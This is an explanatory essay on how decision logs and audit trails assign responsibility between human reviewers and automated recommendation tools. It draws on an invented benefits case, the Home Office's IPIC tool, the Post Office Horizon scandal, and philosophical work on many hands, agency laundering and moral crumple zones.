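# How decision logs allocate responsibility between people and automated processes

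## What a decision log records, and what it means to be responsible

A decision log records the inputs to a particular decision, any recommendation, the people involved, the times and the outcome. Organisations keep these logs where software advises and a person signs off, as in lending, recruitment, medicine and benefit payments. When a decision goes wrong, managers, auditors and courts use the log to find out what happened, and its contents can determine who is held responsible.

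Take an invented example. A benefits agency uses a tool that recommends recovering overpaid benefit from claimants. Officer J.M. works through the recommendations, and one morning's log includes this (invented) entry:

| Time | Event | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 09:14:03 | Tool shows J.M. a recommendation to recover £3,180 from a claimant | shown |
| 09:14:11 | J.M. responds | accepted |
| 09:14:12 | System sends the claimant a letter | issued |

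The recommendation was wrong.

J.M. is the reviewer, the person who accepts or rejects an automated recommendation in a particular case. If the log is accurate, the entry proves that someone using J.M.'s account accepted a demand for that sum eight seconds after it appeared, and that the letter followed. It does not prove that J.M. opened the claimant's file, understood where the figure came from or believed it. It also doesn't show whether J.M. had the power to change the amount, or what would have happened if J.M. had overridden the recommendation, meaning rejected or changed it. Eight seconds seems too short to examine a case, but J.M. might have gone through the file earlier that morning, and the log would still record only "accepted".

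### Event logs, audit trails and decision logs

People use several names for records of this kind, and the differences matter. The simplest is an event log, a running list of what a system did. The glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, similarly describes an *audit log* as a chronological record of system activities. Under NIST's entry for *audit trail*, the record must also allow someone to reconstruct the sequence of events that led to an operation, from its beginning to its result. An audit trail puts events in order and ties them to users.

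A decision log records one decision and the grounds for it. James Alan Miller, an editor at the trade publisher TechTarget, calls this kind of record a "decision trail" and distinguishes it from an audit trail. He says an audit trail can show what happened, when, who did it and whether someone approved it. A decision trail must also show the evidence available, how the software interpreted it, what the reviewer saw, what the reviewer questioned or changed, which policy applied and who owned the final decision. Miller considers these additions necessary because software now often influences the intermediate steps of a decision, even when a person takes the final one. The reviewer may be working from a summary or a score without seeing the original record.

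By that standard, the J.M. entry is only part of an audit trail, whatever the agency calls the file. It includes the recommendation and the response but not the screen.

### Four questions in one

Suppose the claimant complains, and a manager asks who is responsible. The manager could be asking who caused the wrong letter, who must explain it, who deserves blame, or who is legally liable. *Responsibility for scientific misconduct in collaborative papers*, which deals with fraud in research teams, begins by separating a person's assigned tasks from their causal role, and both from moral or legal fault.

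Cause is usually the easiest of these to establish, but it settles the least about who is responsible. J.M.'s acceptance was a cause of the letter if the letter would not have gone out without it. The tool's error and the decision to let letters go out without a second check were also causes. In *Designing Responsibility*, the political theorist Dennis Thompson (2017) borrows the philosopher Joel Feinberg's distinction between being one causal factor among many and being singled out as *the* cause. Singling someone out requires a further judgement, often about what we expect of a person in that position. A reader who finds a single name in a log entry can make that judgement without noticing.

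Answerability is the duty to explain and justify a decision to someone entitled to ask. Accountability adds the possibility of consequences. *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) takes its understanding of accountability from Mark Bovens, a scholar of public administration. In his model, an actor gives an account, a forum receives it and can act on it, and a relationship between them obliges the actor to give it. Different forums need different information. A claimant wants to know why the agency thinks she owes £3,180, while an auditor may want to know how often the tool gets such debts wrong. The decision owner, the named person who must answer for a decision or a class of decisions, may have had no part in the case and could be a head of service who has never heard of the claimant.

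People can also be legally liable for harm they are not to blame for. In *Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making*, on the Blog of the APA, Trystan Goetze recalls the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's proposal to make software developers strictly liable for their products, as the makers of hazardous materials can be, even where they have done nothing wrong. Goetze focuses on people who ought to put things right without being to blame, such as a parent who apologises for what a child broke and cleans up. Similarly, the agency could owe the claimant an apology and a remedy before anyone has worked out whose fault the letter was.

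### Control and knowledge

Philosophers usually hold that a person deserves blame for an action only if she had enough control over what she did and knew enough about what she was doing. *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018) illustrates the knowledge condition with John, who presses a button on a wall and starts a treadmill that Mary is standing on. She falls and breaks an arm. If John thought the button was a light switch, he seems to have an excuse. The article lists four things he may need to be aware of before we can blame him: what he is doing, what makes it wrong, what its consequences might be, and that he could do something else.

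J.M. presumably knew that accepting would send a letter, but probably didn't know that the letter would be wrong. Ignorance does not always excuse, however. If John threw away the operating booklet unread on the day the fitness centre hired him, most philosophers would trace the blame back to that earlier lapse. The claimant's file is J.M.'s equivalent of the booklet. If J.M. could open the file with one click and checking it was part of the job, then J.M. is at least partly to blame for not knowing. But if the screen showed only a name, a sum and two buttons, J.M. had nothing to read.

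Some philosophers, including Michael Zimmerman and Gideon Rosen, argue for a stricter test, under which a person is to blame for the earlier lapse only if she knew at the time that it was a lapse. J.M. would have to have skipped the file while aware that skipping it was wrong. An officer who has accepted hundreds of recommendations without trouble may never have had that thought. The standard reply is that this test would let people escape blame by taking care not to think, and that it is enough to hold the relevant belief without consciously thinking about it. This reply seems right for rubber-stamping, which means accepting recommendations without examining the case. An officer who would say, if asked, that the tool makes mistakes can be to blame without having this in mind at every click.

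A reviewer can also read the file and still go wrong. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation despite contrary evidence, or to overlook a problem because the system didn't flag it. *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2012), which also applies the term to trusting a machine too little, gives the case of the USS *Vincennes*, a cruiser with an advanced system for tracking targets. In 1988 it shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. Two nearby warships had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but their captains didn't dispute the cruiser's identification because they assumed its system gave its crew information they lacked. So even if the agency could prove that J.M. opened the file, that would not show that J.M. weighed its contents against the recommendation.

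How much control J.M. had depends on whether J.M.'s account could reject a recommendation or amend the sum, and on how many cases the agency expected by lunchtime. Thompson examines two excuses that officials give about control. When officials say "I had no choice", they seldom mean that they were literally compelled; they usually mean that they did not choose the range of options. If J.M. could only accept or refer the case upwards, J.M. is responsible for accepting when referral was possible, and someone else is responsible for the lack of any other option. "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have" is a weaker excuse, because every officer in the building could say it and then nobody would be responsible. Thompson therefore sets aside any other action that was waiting to produce the same outcome, and counts an official's action as a cause if the outcome would not then have happened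 without it.

Much the same reasoning applies to the managers. Thompson thinks it is enough that they should have known such mistakes were probable, even if they did not foresee J.M.'s in particular. Such mistakes are probable when staff have strong reasons to finish quickly.

### Many hands, and the responsibility gap

The entry does not name the people who supplied the tool, chose the data, approved the tool for live cases or set the pace of work. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), Thompson called this the problem of many hands, in which so many officials contribute to a decision, in so many ways, that it is difficult to assign moral responsibility to any of them. He thought that the usual responses, which look to the hierarchy or to the whole collective, distort the idea of responsibility. He proposed instead asking what each individual caused and what excuse each has.

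The standard example in computing is the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine that gave six patients massive overdoses in the 1980s and contributed to the deaths of three. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists software errors, inadequate testing, a bad interface, exaggerated claims of reliability and poor follow-up of accident reports as contributing factors. One operator missed an overdose because she had grown used to cryptic error messages, most of which had nothing to do with patient safety. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner, who analysed the accidents, found it hard to blame any single person.

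Ibo van de Poel, Lambèr Royakkers, Sjoerd Zwart and their co-authors define the problem more strictly in *Moral Responsibility and the Problem of Many Hands*, a book discussed in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. For them, it arises when we can reasonably hold a group responsible for an outcome but not any individual in it. A patient inquiry may still find responsible individuals under Thompson's definition, but under this one there are none to find, so a log that identified one would be misleading.

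The agency can also be responsible without J.M. being any less so. *Responsibility as an Obstacle to Good Policy*, a paper about lifestyle-related disease, gives the example of two assassins who independently shoot the mayor. Either bullet would have killed her, and each assassin is fully responsible. The paper warns that people nonetheless tend to lower their estimate of one person's responsibility once they have identified another's. If that is right, naming J.M. in the log draws attention to J.M. and takes some away from everyone else.

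The responsibility gap is a different problem from many hands, though the two often occur together. Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that as machines become more complex and harder to control, it becomes less reasonable to hold people responsible for what they do. Goetze explains the gap using the two conditions above. Nobody has direct control over a system that decides without human approval, and if its decisions are also unpredictable, nobody has the knowledge either. With many hands, several people may each have had some control and some knowledge, and the difficulty is working out how much responsibility each of them bears.

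At the benefits agency, J.M. stood between the tool and the letter, and so appears to fill the responsibility gap. But the entry doesn't show whether J.M. had enough control and knowledge to be responsible. If J.M. did not, recording the name may help the people who chose the tool to obscure their own part (agency laundering), or it may leave J.M. taking the blame for a system that J.M. hardly controlled (a moral crumple zone).

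### The case for detailed logging

If the agency had kept no record, the claimant would face a demand for £3,180 and be unable to find out which data produced it. The agency could not tell whether the tool, the data or the officer had failed, or trace other claimants who had received the same wrong letter. J.M. would have nothing to offer in defence. Without a record, nobody can reliably reconstruct, contest or correct a decision, and the least powerful people involved probably lose the most.

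Cobbe and colleagues make the most thorough version of this argument. They want organisations to make automated decision-making "reviewable" by keeping suitable records at every stage, from commissioning the system and building the model to using and investigating it. The idea comes from English administrative law, in which courts mostly consider whether a public body followed a proper process rather than whether the outcome was right. Faults often begin outside the model, in an organisation's reason for buying it or in a careless assumption about how staff would use it. Minutes, test results and training materials might reveal these faults, which an explanation of the model's arithmetic would miss.

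For the moment of use, they call for a record of the model's inputs and outputs, what the user saw, how the system presented it, and what actually happened. The last item matters most here because written procedures and daily practice tend to drift apart. The agency's manual may require officers to check every file, but that is not evidence that J.M. checked this one.

*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) turns the general case into a specification for large language models. Many organisations are now adopting these systems, and European law is set to make automatic logging compulsory for high-risk uses. The paper starts from two hypothetical failures. In one, a bank's chatbot steers a customer towards an unsuitable mortgage. In the other, a hospital finds that patients with abnormal test results are waiting too long for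 follow-up, and that in many of these cases a doctor had used a note-drafting assistant. Investigators need to know which version of the model was running, with what settings, and who had approved it. The hospital also needs to know how often doctors accepted the draft with minimal edits. In many organisations, these facts are scattered across configuration files, tracking tools and emails.

Every event in their proposed trail carries the same core fields:

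- an identifier for the event, and the time
- the system, the actor and the type of event
- identifiers for the model, the dataset and the deployment
- a free-form field for details
- two hashes, and optionally a digital signature.

A hash is a short code that a computer calculates from a piece of data, and it changes if the data changes. The trail calculates each event's hash from that event's content and the previous event's hash. If someone later edits an old event, its hash no longer matches the one stored in the next event, and a simple program can find the mismatch. Someone who could rewrite the entire file could also recalculate every hash. For stronger protection, Ojewale and colleagues suggest signatures and timestamps from an outside service. At the benefits agency, such a chain would give good evidence that nobody had altered the word "accepted" since 09:14:11, but no evidence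 about what happened in the eight seconds before.

The proposal covers human decisions more fully. When someone approves a model for use, waives a standard control or attests that a requirement has been met, the trail records who owns the decision, the rationale, what it applies to, any constraints and the supporting documents. An investigator could use these records to find out who approved the recovery tool for live cases, and on what conditions. But they cover only decisions about the model and its release. When a person accepts a single output, the trail should link that output to the decisions it influences, but the proposal includes no comparable fields for the person's reasons. An agency that adopted the whole scheme could therefore have detailed records of its managers' approvals and still learn very little about J.M.'s.

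The evidence so far is an argument and a working prototype. Ojewale and colleagues leave to future studies the questions of how auditors use such trails and whether keeping them changes anyone's behaviour. They also concede that a trail shows the order of events but not that one caused another.

Cobbe and colleagues warn that an organisation that records everything may bury the facts that matter and expose the private lives of the people in its files. They would keep records that are relevant to the likely forum, accurate, proportionate and comprehensible to the people who will read them. An incomplete record can also mislead readers about where the problem lies. If the agency logs every click that J.M. makes but keeps nothing about how it tested the tool, an investigator will find J.M.'s mistake and miss the agency's.

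## How a complete log can leave nobody answerable

An agency can log every step of a case and still leave an investigator unable to find anyone who has to answer for it. Suppose the claimant complains about the £3,180 demand, and the investigator receives this fuller version of the (still invented) log:

| Time | Event | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 02:10 | System imports the claimant's wages | complete |
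| 02:40 | Tool compares wages with benefit and calculates an overpayment of £3,180 | calculated |
| 02:41 | Tool flags the case for recovery | recommended |
| 09:14:03 | Tool shows J.M. the recommendation | shown |
| 09:14:11 | J.M. responds | accepted |
| 09:14:12 | System sends the claimant a letter | issued |
| Friday | Team leader checks J.M.'s handling of the case | passed |

The claimant's employer pays her every four weeks, so in some months she has two pay days. The tool mistakenly treated the second one as extra income, though every line of the log is accurate.

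### Every step correct

The import copied the wages accurately. The tool applied its rule as the agency had written it, J.M. had authority to accept the sum, and the amount in the demand letter matched the sum J.M. had accepted. Each person can truthfully defend their own part. No step required anyone to ask whether the agency had overpaid this woman, so nobody neglected a duty by not asking.

An investigator can find the gap by writing beside each line the question that someone, or some program, had to answer at that point. The import program had to check whether the wage file had arrived whole, and the team leader had to check whether J.M. had used the right screen and had authority for the sum. Nobody had to check whether the rule worked for people paid every four weeks. The investigator should probably start with whoever ought to have asked that, who may not appear in the log.

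The wording makes the gap harder to see. In the log, the tool calculates, flags and shows, while J.M. only "responds", and the last column records J.M.'s choice as a property of the case rather than as something J.M. did. Real systems do this too. The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, uses a tool called IPIC (Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases) to pick out people for immigration enforcement. In the Home Office's *IPIC Reporting and Offender Management (ROM) User Guide* (2023), staff find cases under tabs marked "recommended", "accepted" and "rejected". A search for a person brings up the recommended action, its status and the date the status changed, according to *Submissions to the Information Commissioner's Office*, a complaint by the London charity Privacy International that draws on redacted Home Office manuals.

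It helps to rewrite the status as a sentence about a person. "J.M. decided that the claimant owed £3,180" is a much stronger claim than "accepted", and the log doesn't support it, because J.M. may have meant only that the letter was ready to send.

Friday's check causes a different problem. Because J.M. passed it, the agency can truthfully tell the claimant that it has reviewed her case and that staff followed the procedure. That doesn't answer her question, which was whether she owes the money. A claimant is better off with an agency that keeps to its rules, but staff can follow a bad rule perfectly. Proof that they followed the procedure is therefore evidence about the debt only if one of its steps could have caught the error.

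A second Home Office tool, the Electronic Monitoring Review Tool, recommended whether someone on immigration bail should keep wearing a GPS ankle tag or move to a handheld tracker. The training materials told caseworkers to consider whether tagging was proportionate at all. On Privacy International's reading, however, the tool could not recommend ending monitoring, and its standard text for the review form stated that the tool had already considered proportionality. A finished form would therefore appear to cover the point whether or not any official had thought about it. Over twelve weeks in 2023, when the Home Office says it used the tool in every review, officials lifted monitoring altogether in 0.9% of cases, though this may be because few people had a good case for release. The Home Office says it dropped the tool that August for lack of evidence that it made the work more efficient,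 but a letter it sent in May 2024 still referred to an automated recommendation.

The quality checks on those reviews also treated the two outcomes differently. A caseworker who had kept someone on the ankle tag received a report with feedback, but if the caseworker had moved someone off it, the checker could send the case back for amendment.

### Unequal reasons: the Home Office's IPIC tool

J.M.'s screen may have had a similar bias, requiring one click to accept a recommendation but an explanation to reject it. IPIC is a well-documented example of this design.

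The Home Office first piloted IPIC in 2016. It uses fixed rules, not machine learning, to recommend which enforcement action to consider next for a particular person. The Home Office has not disclosed the full list of actions, but Privacy International infers from manuals, inspection reports and solicitors' files that they include preparing people for removal from the country, detaining them when they come in to report, and tracing those who have disappeared. Another set of rules appears to pass people's details to bodies that can charge them for healthcare or stop their benefits. Managers assign caseworkers to a group, and the caseworkers go through the recommendations for that group.

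For each person, the caseworker sees tabs for topics such as documents, family, vulnerability and barriers to removal. To reject a recommendation, the caseworker must choose from a menu headed "why do you want to reject this case", which includes the option "reason not listed", and can add an explanation. Putting a case on hold also requires a reason, but accepting a recommendation does not. According to a Guardian report republished by Asian Lite (2024), the official accepts by clicking a single button marked "accept" and confirming that other Home Office systems are up to date.

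The time limits differ as well. Under several sets of rules, a caseworker has 5 days to change an acceptance, which approves an enforcement action, and 20 days to change a rejection, which spares someone from one. Cases of people refused under the EU Settlement Scheme, which covers European residents after Brexit, follow a weekly cycle instead. For one set of rules, the manual tells staff to change an acceptance only if they have made a mistake, but gives no guidance on when to reverse a rejection.

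According to the manuals, reasons for rejection help the Home Office find faults in the rules and the data. That purpose is sensible, but the Home Office learns about the tool's mistakes only from caseworkers who disagree with it. If the tool wrongly recommends detention and a caseworker agrees, IPIC collects no explanation that might expose either mistake. The tool's data protection assessment also suggests that IPIC keeps each recommendation for at least five years but deletes the other personal data. An auditor looking at an old acceptance in IPIC alone would therefore probably not find what the caseworker saw, though other Home Office databases may still hold the facts.

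A caseworker could still write reasons somewhere else. Jeremy Bloom, a solicitor whose firm represents people in these cases, said in a statement published by Privacy International (2025) that officials sometimes accept IPIC recommendations without giving any reasons, and that Home Office records of its use lack detail. He is on one side of the dispute, and his firm's files are not a random sample.

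The Home Office replied to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK regulator for data protection and freedom of information, and the ICO's *Freedom of Information Act 2000 (FOIA) Decision notice* (2024) sets out the reply. The Home Office said that a member of staff considers every recommendation, that managers set no targets for accepting or rejecting them, and that it encourages staff to reject a recommendation when the action is inappropriate. It added that accepting a recommendation does not start the action, because staff must still enter it in the main casework systems.

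The last point is in dispute. Privacy International writes that an accepted recommendation leads to action, but it also quotes a manual that supports the Home Office, at least for digital reporting, where staff who accept a recommendation must set the person up themselves. That step gives a caseworker another chance to think, though it may be routine data entry.

The Home Office has not answered the complaint about unequal reasons, even if it is right on every point. A caseworker can review every case, with no target to meet, and still find one answer quicker to give than the other. It is also unclear what a caseworker is agreeing to by accepting a recommendation. The Home Office told the ICO that "accept" means the immigration action is appropriate, but also that IPIC only recommends which case a caseworker should deal with first. An official who later had to defend an acceptance could choose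 whichever meaning was safer.

The Home Office's own evaluation of the pilot found an "increased accepted rate" compared with earlier systems. Privacy International cites this as a sign that the design encourages rubber-stamping, but the rate could equally have risen because the tool found more suitable cases than staff had found by hand. The evaluation also found that staff chose the "not listed" reason disproportionately often. Even compulsory reasons can therefore be uninformative, so requiring them for both answers might not fix the imbalance.

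The ICO accepted the Home Office's account in its 2024 notice, but it was deciding whether the Home Office could withhold parts of its documents and did not examine how carefully caseworkers review recommendations. Privacy International raised that question in a data protection complaint on 18 August 2025 and asked the ICO to order the Home Office to stop processing data with both tools. Computer Weekly's *ICO investigates lawfulness of algorithms used in immigration enforcement* reported an investigation in its headline but quoted no statement from the ICO. At the end of May 2026, Privacy International's page on the case, *Complaint against the UK's automated recommendation tools in immigration operations* (2025), listed no outcome. The charity has made a strong case about how the screens work but has much less evidence about how caseworkers use them.

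### Agency laundering

At the benefits agency, the head of service tells the claimant that the tool recommended recovery and an officer accepted it. Both statements are true. But suppose the head of service chose this tool because it would recover more money, and expected officers to accept nearly all its recommendations. Then the answer leaves out the most important decision, which was the head of service's choice of tool.

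Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021), in *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies*, describe this as a distinct moral wrong. The name comes from money laundering, in which someone mixes illicit cash with legitimate income to hide its source. In their definition, a person or organisation launders its agency when five conditions hold:

1. It is morally responsible for some area of decisions.
2. It ensures that something or someone else plays a part in causing what happens there.
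3. It presents that process or person, openly or by implication, as neutral, reliable or otherwise suitable.
4. It thereby obscures how much it caused itself.
5. As a result, it fails to account properly for events in its area.

The first example involves no technology. The chair of a university department wants to abolish a subject, say phlogiston studies, and has the authority to do so. To avoid the phlogistologists' anger, the chair appoints a committee of people known to want the same thing. When colleagues complain, the chair replies that it was the committee's decision.

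The chair might instead hand the decision to a committee out of a belief that departments should govern themselves. Almost everyone in the department still opposes phlogiston studies, so the chair knows how any full committee will vote. The first three conditions still hold, and the fourth plausibly does too. Rubel and colleagues think this is honest delegation because the fifth condition fails. The chair has to account only for creating the committee, and can do so truthfully.

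The two committees could leave identical minutes, because they differ in what the chair wanted and why, neither of which would be in the minutes. Similarly, no amount of detail about J.M.'s morning could show whether the head of service delegated honestly. The investigator would need the business case for the tool, the forecasts of money recovered, and any warnings about its errors. The head of service's answer is also evidence, because someone who delegated honestly should be able to say why they chose the tool and why they thought officers could catch its mistakes.

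Houston's school district used a statistical system called EVAAS to judge teachers partly by their pupils' test results, and dismissed teachers the system rated ineffective. The scores depend on one another, so checking one teacher's score means recalculating everybody's, at great expense. The district defended the system as a reliable measure of student progress, which is different from how much a particular teacher contributed to that progress. In 2014 the American Statistical Association noted that most studies find teachers have only a marginal effect on the test scores that such systems use. Rubel and colleagues conclude that the district gave dismissed teachers a faulty account of why they had lost their jobs, and drew attention away from its own decision to rely on the scores.

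The district might simply have misunderstood the statistics. Rubel and colleagues would probably not accept that as a defence, because they say, when discussing Facebook's advertising system, that a company can launder its agency even if it was only negligent. "Laundering" is therefore a harsh word for some of the conduct it covers, but this broad definition lets an investigator ask who chose the system without first proving bad faith.

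### Files in Islamabad

Offices spread responsibility through their records long before they had software. The anthropologist Matthew Hull described the paper files of the Capital Development Authority, which plans and administers much of Islamabad, in an article, *The File* (2003), and a book, *Government of Paper* (2012). Each case had its own file. Officials added signed and dated notes to a running sheet and passed the file up or down the hierarchy.

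These practices descend from British colonial government, which wanted to know exactly which official had written what, and when. Hull found that officials could use the resulting files to avoid individual responsibility for a decision. An official could send the file to others for their views, and each of them would add a note and a signature. By the time a senior officer approved the proposal, the file had accurately recorded so many people's contributions that the decision belonged to the organisation rather than to any one official.

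Hull's study covers one organisation, so it doesn't show how common this is, but it suggests caution about long lists of approvals, which organisations often offer as evidence of care. An investigator should find out which signatories could have stopped the decision and which contributed anything to it. The Islamabad files were better than J.M.'s log in one respect, because officials wrote their notes in words and a reader could sometimes see who had doubts. Software that offers only "accept" can collect just as many names without recording any doubts.

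### When the log leads to one person

The agency could also use J.M.'s log in the opposite way. If a newspaper takes up the claimant's case, a spokesperson can say that the tool only makes recommendations and that an officer took the decision, and can point to the log, which records that decision to the second. Rubel and colleagues' definition doesn't require the other party to be a machine, so an organisation can launder its agency through an employee.

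In her 2019 paper "Moral Crumple Zones", the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses that term for a person in J.M.'s position. A car's crumple zone takes the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that the human operator of a highly automated system can take the blame and so protect the technology's reputation, even when the operator had little control over the system.

One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve stuck open and the reactor lost coolant. A light on the control panel went out when the system commanded the valve to close, and the crew thought this meant the valve had closed. They did not realise what was happening for more than two hours. The operators made serious mistakes, but the presidential commission that investigated the accident also criticised their training, the design of the control room, the companies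 involved and the regulator. The light was like the word "accepted" in J.M.'s log in that people took it as evidence of more than it showed.

People in a moral crumple zone may have done something wrong. In 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Arizona. US accident investigators found that the safety driver had been looking at her phone, but they also criticised Uber's risk assessment and its supervision of drivers. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, and in 2023 the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment. Even if she deserved some of the blame, her share may not have been the right one. Similarly, J.M.'s share of the blame would not excuse whoever approved a rule that misread four-weekly wages.

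The British Post Office cases went much further because the records themselves were unreliable. From 1999 the Post Office installed Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, in branches that self-employed sub-postmasters ran under contract. When Horizon showed a shortfall at a branch, the Post Office demanded the money from the sub-postmaster. It also prosecuted many sub-postmasters for theft, fraud or false accounting. By 2015 courts had convicted more than 900 people in cases that relied on Horizon, most of them prosecuted by the Post Office itself.

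Sub-postmasters had to approve their accounts at the end of each trading period. In 2019 the High Court judge Peter Fraser found that Horizon gave them no on-screen way to dispute a shortfall. To move on to the next period, they had to pay it at once or agree to settle it later. Anyone who thought the figure was wrong had to ring a helpline, while the system recorded that they had accepted it.

Lee Castleton, who ran a branch in Bridlington, rang the helpline dozens of times. The Post Office sued him for a shortfall of about £25,000, and he defended himself without a lawyer. In 2007 the judge held that, because Castleton had signed the accounts, he had to prove them wrong. He lost, and legal costs of £321,000 bankrupted him.

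Castleton could hardly have proved the accounts wrong with the evidence he had. Fujitsu held the detailed transaction data, and the Post Office decided when to ask for it. In a second judgment in 2019, Fraser found that Horizon contained bugs that could create false shortfalls, and that Fujitsu staff could change branch accounts remotely without the sub-postmaster's knowledge. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in 2021, and Parliament overturned hundreds more by statute in 2024.

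The comparison with J.M. is imperfect because Horizon was an accounting system and did not make recommendations for sub-postmasters to review. But in both cases the organisation treated an acceptance as proof that the person agreed with a figure that the system gave them little or no way to check.

### Who designs the log, who reads it and who is missing

The agency used J.M.'s log to tell the claimant that everyone had followed the procedure, then used the same unchanged log to tell a newspaper that J.M. had made the decision. It could do both partly because it had designed the log to require a status and a time for an acceptance, and an explanation for a rejection. Whoever designs the fields also decides what an employee can later prove. If the screen has no box for doubts, an officer who has doubts must record them elsewhere.

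Who can read the log matters just as much. A claimant who sees only the letter cannot point out that the tool has misread her pay dates, and J.M. would need to see colleagues' entries to show that they accepted similar cases just as quickly. IPIC managers can run reports on all activity in the tool for periods of up to six months, but Privacy International needed almost a year and a complaint to the regulator to obtain redacted manuals. The ICO accepted the Home Office's reason for secrecy, which was that people might use details of the tool's priorities to avoid enforcement. But secrecy also means that almost no one outside the department that keeps the record can interpret it.

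Some officials can read a record but cannot correct it. The ICO's *Home Office reprimanded after personal information failings at UK border* describes Helios, a system that replaced an older border database in October 2024. Staff could no longer amend wrong entries themselves and had no proper channel for reporting them. In the first ten days, they sent 87 correction requests to a team that could no longer make the changes. The Home Office later introduced a temporary reporting system. By March 2026, staff had used it to raise more than 6,500 incidents, and the department had removed around 5,000 incorrect records. A border officer who stopped a traveller because of one of those records might well be easier to identify than whoever created it.

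A log can also omit the machine's part in a decision. The campaign group Big Brother Watch, summarising a report by the police inspectorate, says that forces do not record how they use facial recognition to search for suspects, and that some officers have treated its probability scores as certainties. An arrest record could then name the officer and the suspect but omit the software that led one to the other. The officer would seem to have acted on their own judgement, and the suspect's lawyer would not know there was a score to challenge.

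At the benefits agency, the software is in the log, but the manager who approved its rule about pay dates is not.

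## Why organisations and officials keep records that protect them

The officer, the managers and the agency's lawyers can produce a log like J.M.'s without meaning to hide anything, if each of them chooses, for their own reasons, whatever will be easiest to defend later.

### What J.M. risks by disagreeing

Suppose J.M. suspects that the tool has misread the claimant's pay dates. J.M. can accept or override the recommendation, and the claimant may or may not owe the money, so there are four possible results. The points below are invented and measure only how much trouble each result would cause J.M., not any harm to the claimant or the agency.

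| | Claimant owes the money | Claimant owes nothing |
|---|---|---|
| J.M. accepts | 0 (nobody notices) | 2 (J.M. followed the tool, like everyone else) |
| J.M. overrides | 10 (J.M. ignored the tool and lost £3,180) | 1 (J.M. was right, but had to write an explanation) |

If J.M. wrongly accepts the tool's recommendation, the mistake is discovered only if the claimant complains, and J.M. can then point to the tool and to colleagues who would have done the same. After a wrong override, J.M. is the only person who departed from the recommendation.

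If J.M. puts the chance that the tool is wrong at *p*, the average penalty to J.M. is 2*p* points for accepting and 10(1 − *p*) + *p*, or 10 − 9*p*, for overriding. Accepting is the safer choice for J.M. whenever *p* is below 10/11, about 91%. If a wrong demand and a missed debt were equally bad for the public, J.M. ought to override as soon as *p* passed 50%. But an officer who thinks the tool is 80% likely to be wrong still does better to accept, with an average penalty of 1.6 points instead of 2.8.

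The threshold is high mainly because of the 10-point penalty for a wrong override. If the agency also required reasons for acceptances, which the Home Office's IPIC tool does not, each acceptance would add one point and the threshold would fall only to 82%. Raising the penalty for a wrong acceptance to 10 points instead would lower it to 53%, but if the screen shows only a name and a sum, J.M. would then be penalised for an error that J.M. had no way to see. If explaining an override took so long that it added 2 points instead of 1, overriding would never be the safer choice, however sure J.M. was.

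Few officers calculate like this, and many would override a demand they thought was wrong, whatever the consequences for themselves. But the agency still can't treat an acceptance as evidence that J.M. agreed, because an officer with serious doubts also has good reason to accept.

### How common defensive decisions are

In *C. Y. A.*, Artinger, Artinger and Gigerenzer (2018) call a decision defensive when a manager believes one option is best for the organisation but deliberately chooses another because it is safer for the manager. They asked 950 managers in a large German public administration how many of their ten most important decisions in the past year had a defensive component. The average was 2.5. Eighty per cent admitted to at least one, and 17% said that at least half of theirs were defensive.

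The sample was not random. Managers were asked to forward an emailed invitation down through six levels of the hierarchy, and perhaps 1,500 to 2,700 of about 20,000 received it. Artinger and colleagues think their figures are too low, because people under-report this sort of behaviour and superiors who feared the answers may not have passed the invitation on. That's plausible, though managers fed up with a defensive culture may also have been keener to reply.

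The paper opens with managers who have already made a decision but hire a consulting firm so that they can blame it if things go wrong. The survey was not about automated recommendations, but an officer can blame a recommendation tool in the same way, without having to hire anyone, because the tool is already on the screen.

Nearly 300 managers described a defensive decision they had made. The most common motive was avoiding conflict with colleagues or subordinates (35% of the examples), followed by giving in to pressure from superiors (19%). One manager kept a senior member of staff who was damaging the team. Another hired an internal candidate over a better external one because superiors wanted it. The 10 in J.M.'s table may therefore reflect a wish to avoid an awkward conversation with the team leader that afternoon more than concern about a future inquiry.

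Defensive decisions were rarer in teams that responded to errors by looking for the cause rather than someone to blame. The correlation was moderate (−0.31), and a survey at one point in time can't show which came first. A later experiment gives some support for a causal link. In *Coping with uncertainty*, Artinger, Marx-Fleck and colleagues (2025) gave scenarios to 315 managers in a large organisation and found more defensive choices when the team felt unsafe and its leader also seemed inauthentic. An authentic leader offset the effect of an unsafe team. The choices were hypothetical, but they suggest that an agency could change J.M.'s table by changing how managers react to mistakes.

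### Protocol in place of discretion

In *The Blame Game* (2011), the political scientist Christopher Hood sorts the ways organisations avoid blame into three groups. Presentational strategies change how people see an event, through excuses, spin and timing. Agency strategies move formal responsibility elsewhere, for instance to a contractor. Policy strategies change what the organisation does, so that critics have less to attack.

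A benefits agency could use any of Hood's policy strategies. It could stop offering a risky service, such as advice by telephone (abstinence), make claimants responsible for checking their own payments (individualisation), or buy the same tool as every other agency so that no one can single it out (herding). Above all, it could replace officers' discretion with fixed rules (protocolisation), so that an officer whose decision is challenged can point to a rule instead of having to defend a judgement.

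A recommendation tool leaves staff less discretion than a manual does. Two officers may interpret a manual differently, but the tool gives J.M. a single answer for a named claimant. The discretion now lies with whoever decided how the tool should treat four-weekly wages. They made that decision once for thousands of people, and probably never had to explain it to any of them.

An agency's motive for adopting strict rules is hard to infer from the rules themselves. It might have adopted them to protect itself or because its officers had been treating similar claimants differently.

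In *The Audit Society* (1997), Michael Power, a professor of accounting, argues that auditors often can't inspect the quality of work directly, so they inspect the organisation's system for controlling quality. The organisation then has to produce evidence that the system is running. Power describes two ways this can go wrong. Staff may produce paperwork for the auditors and carry on as before, which he calls decoupling, or the demands of the audit may take over the work itself, which he calls colonisation.

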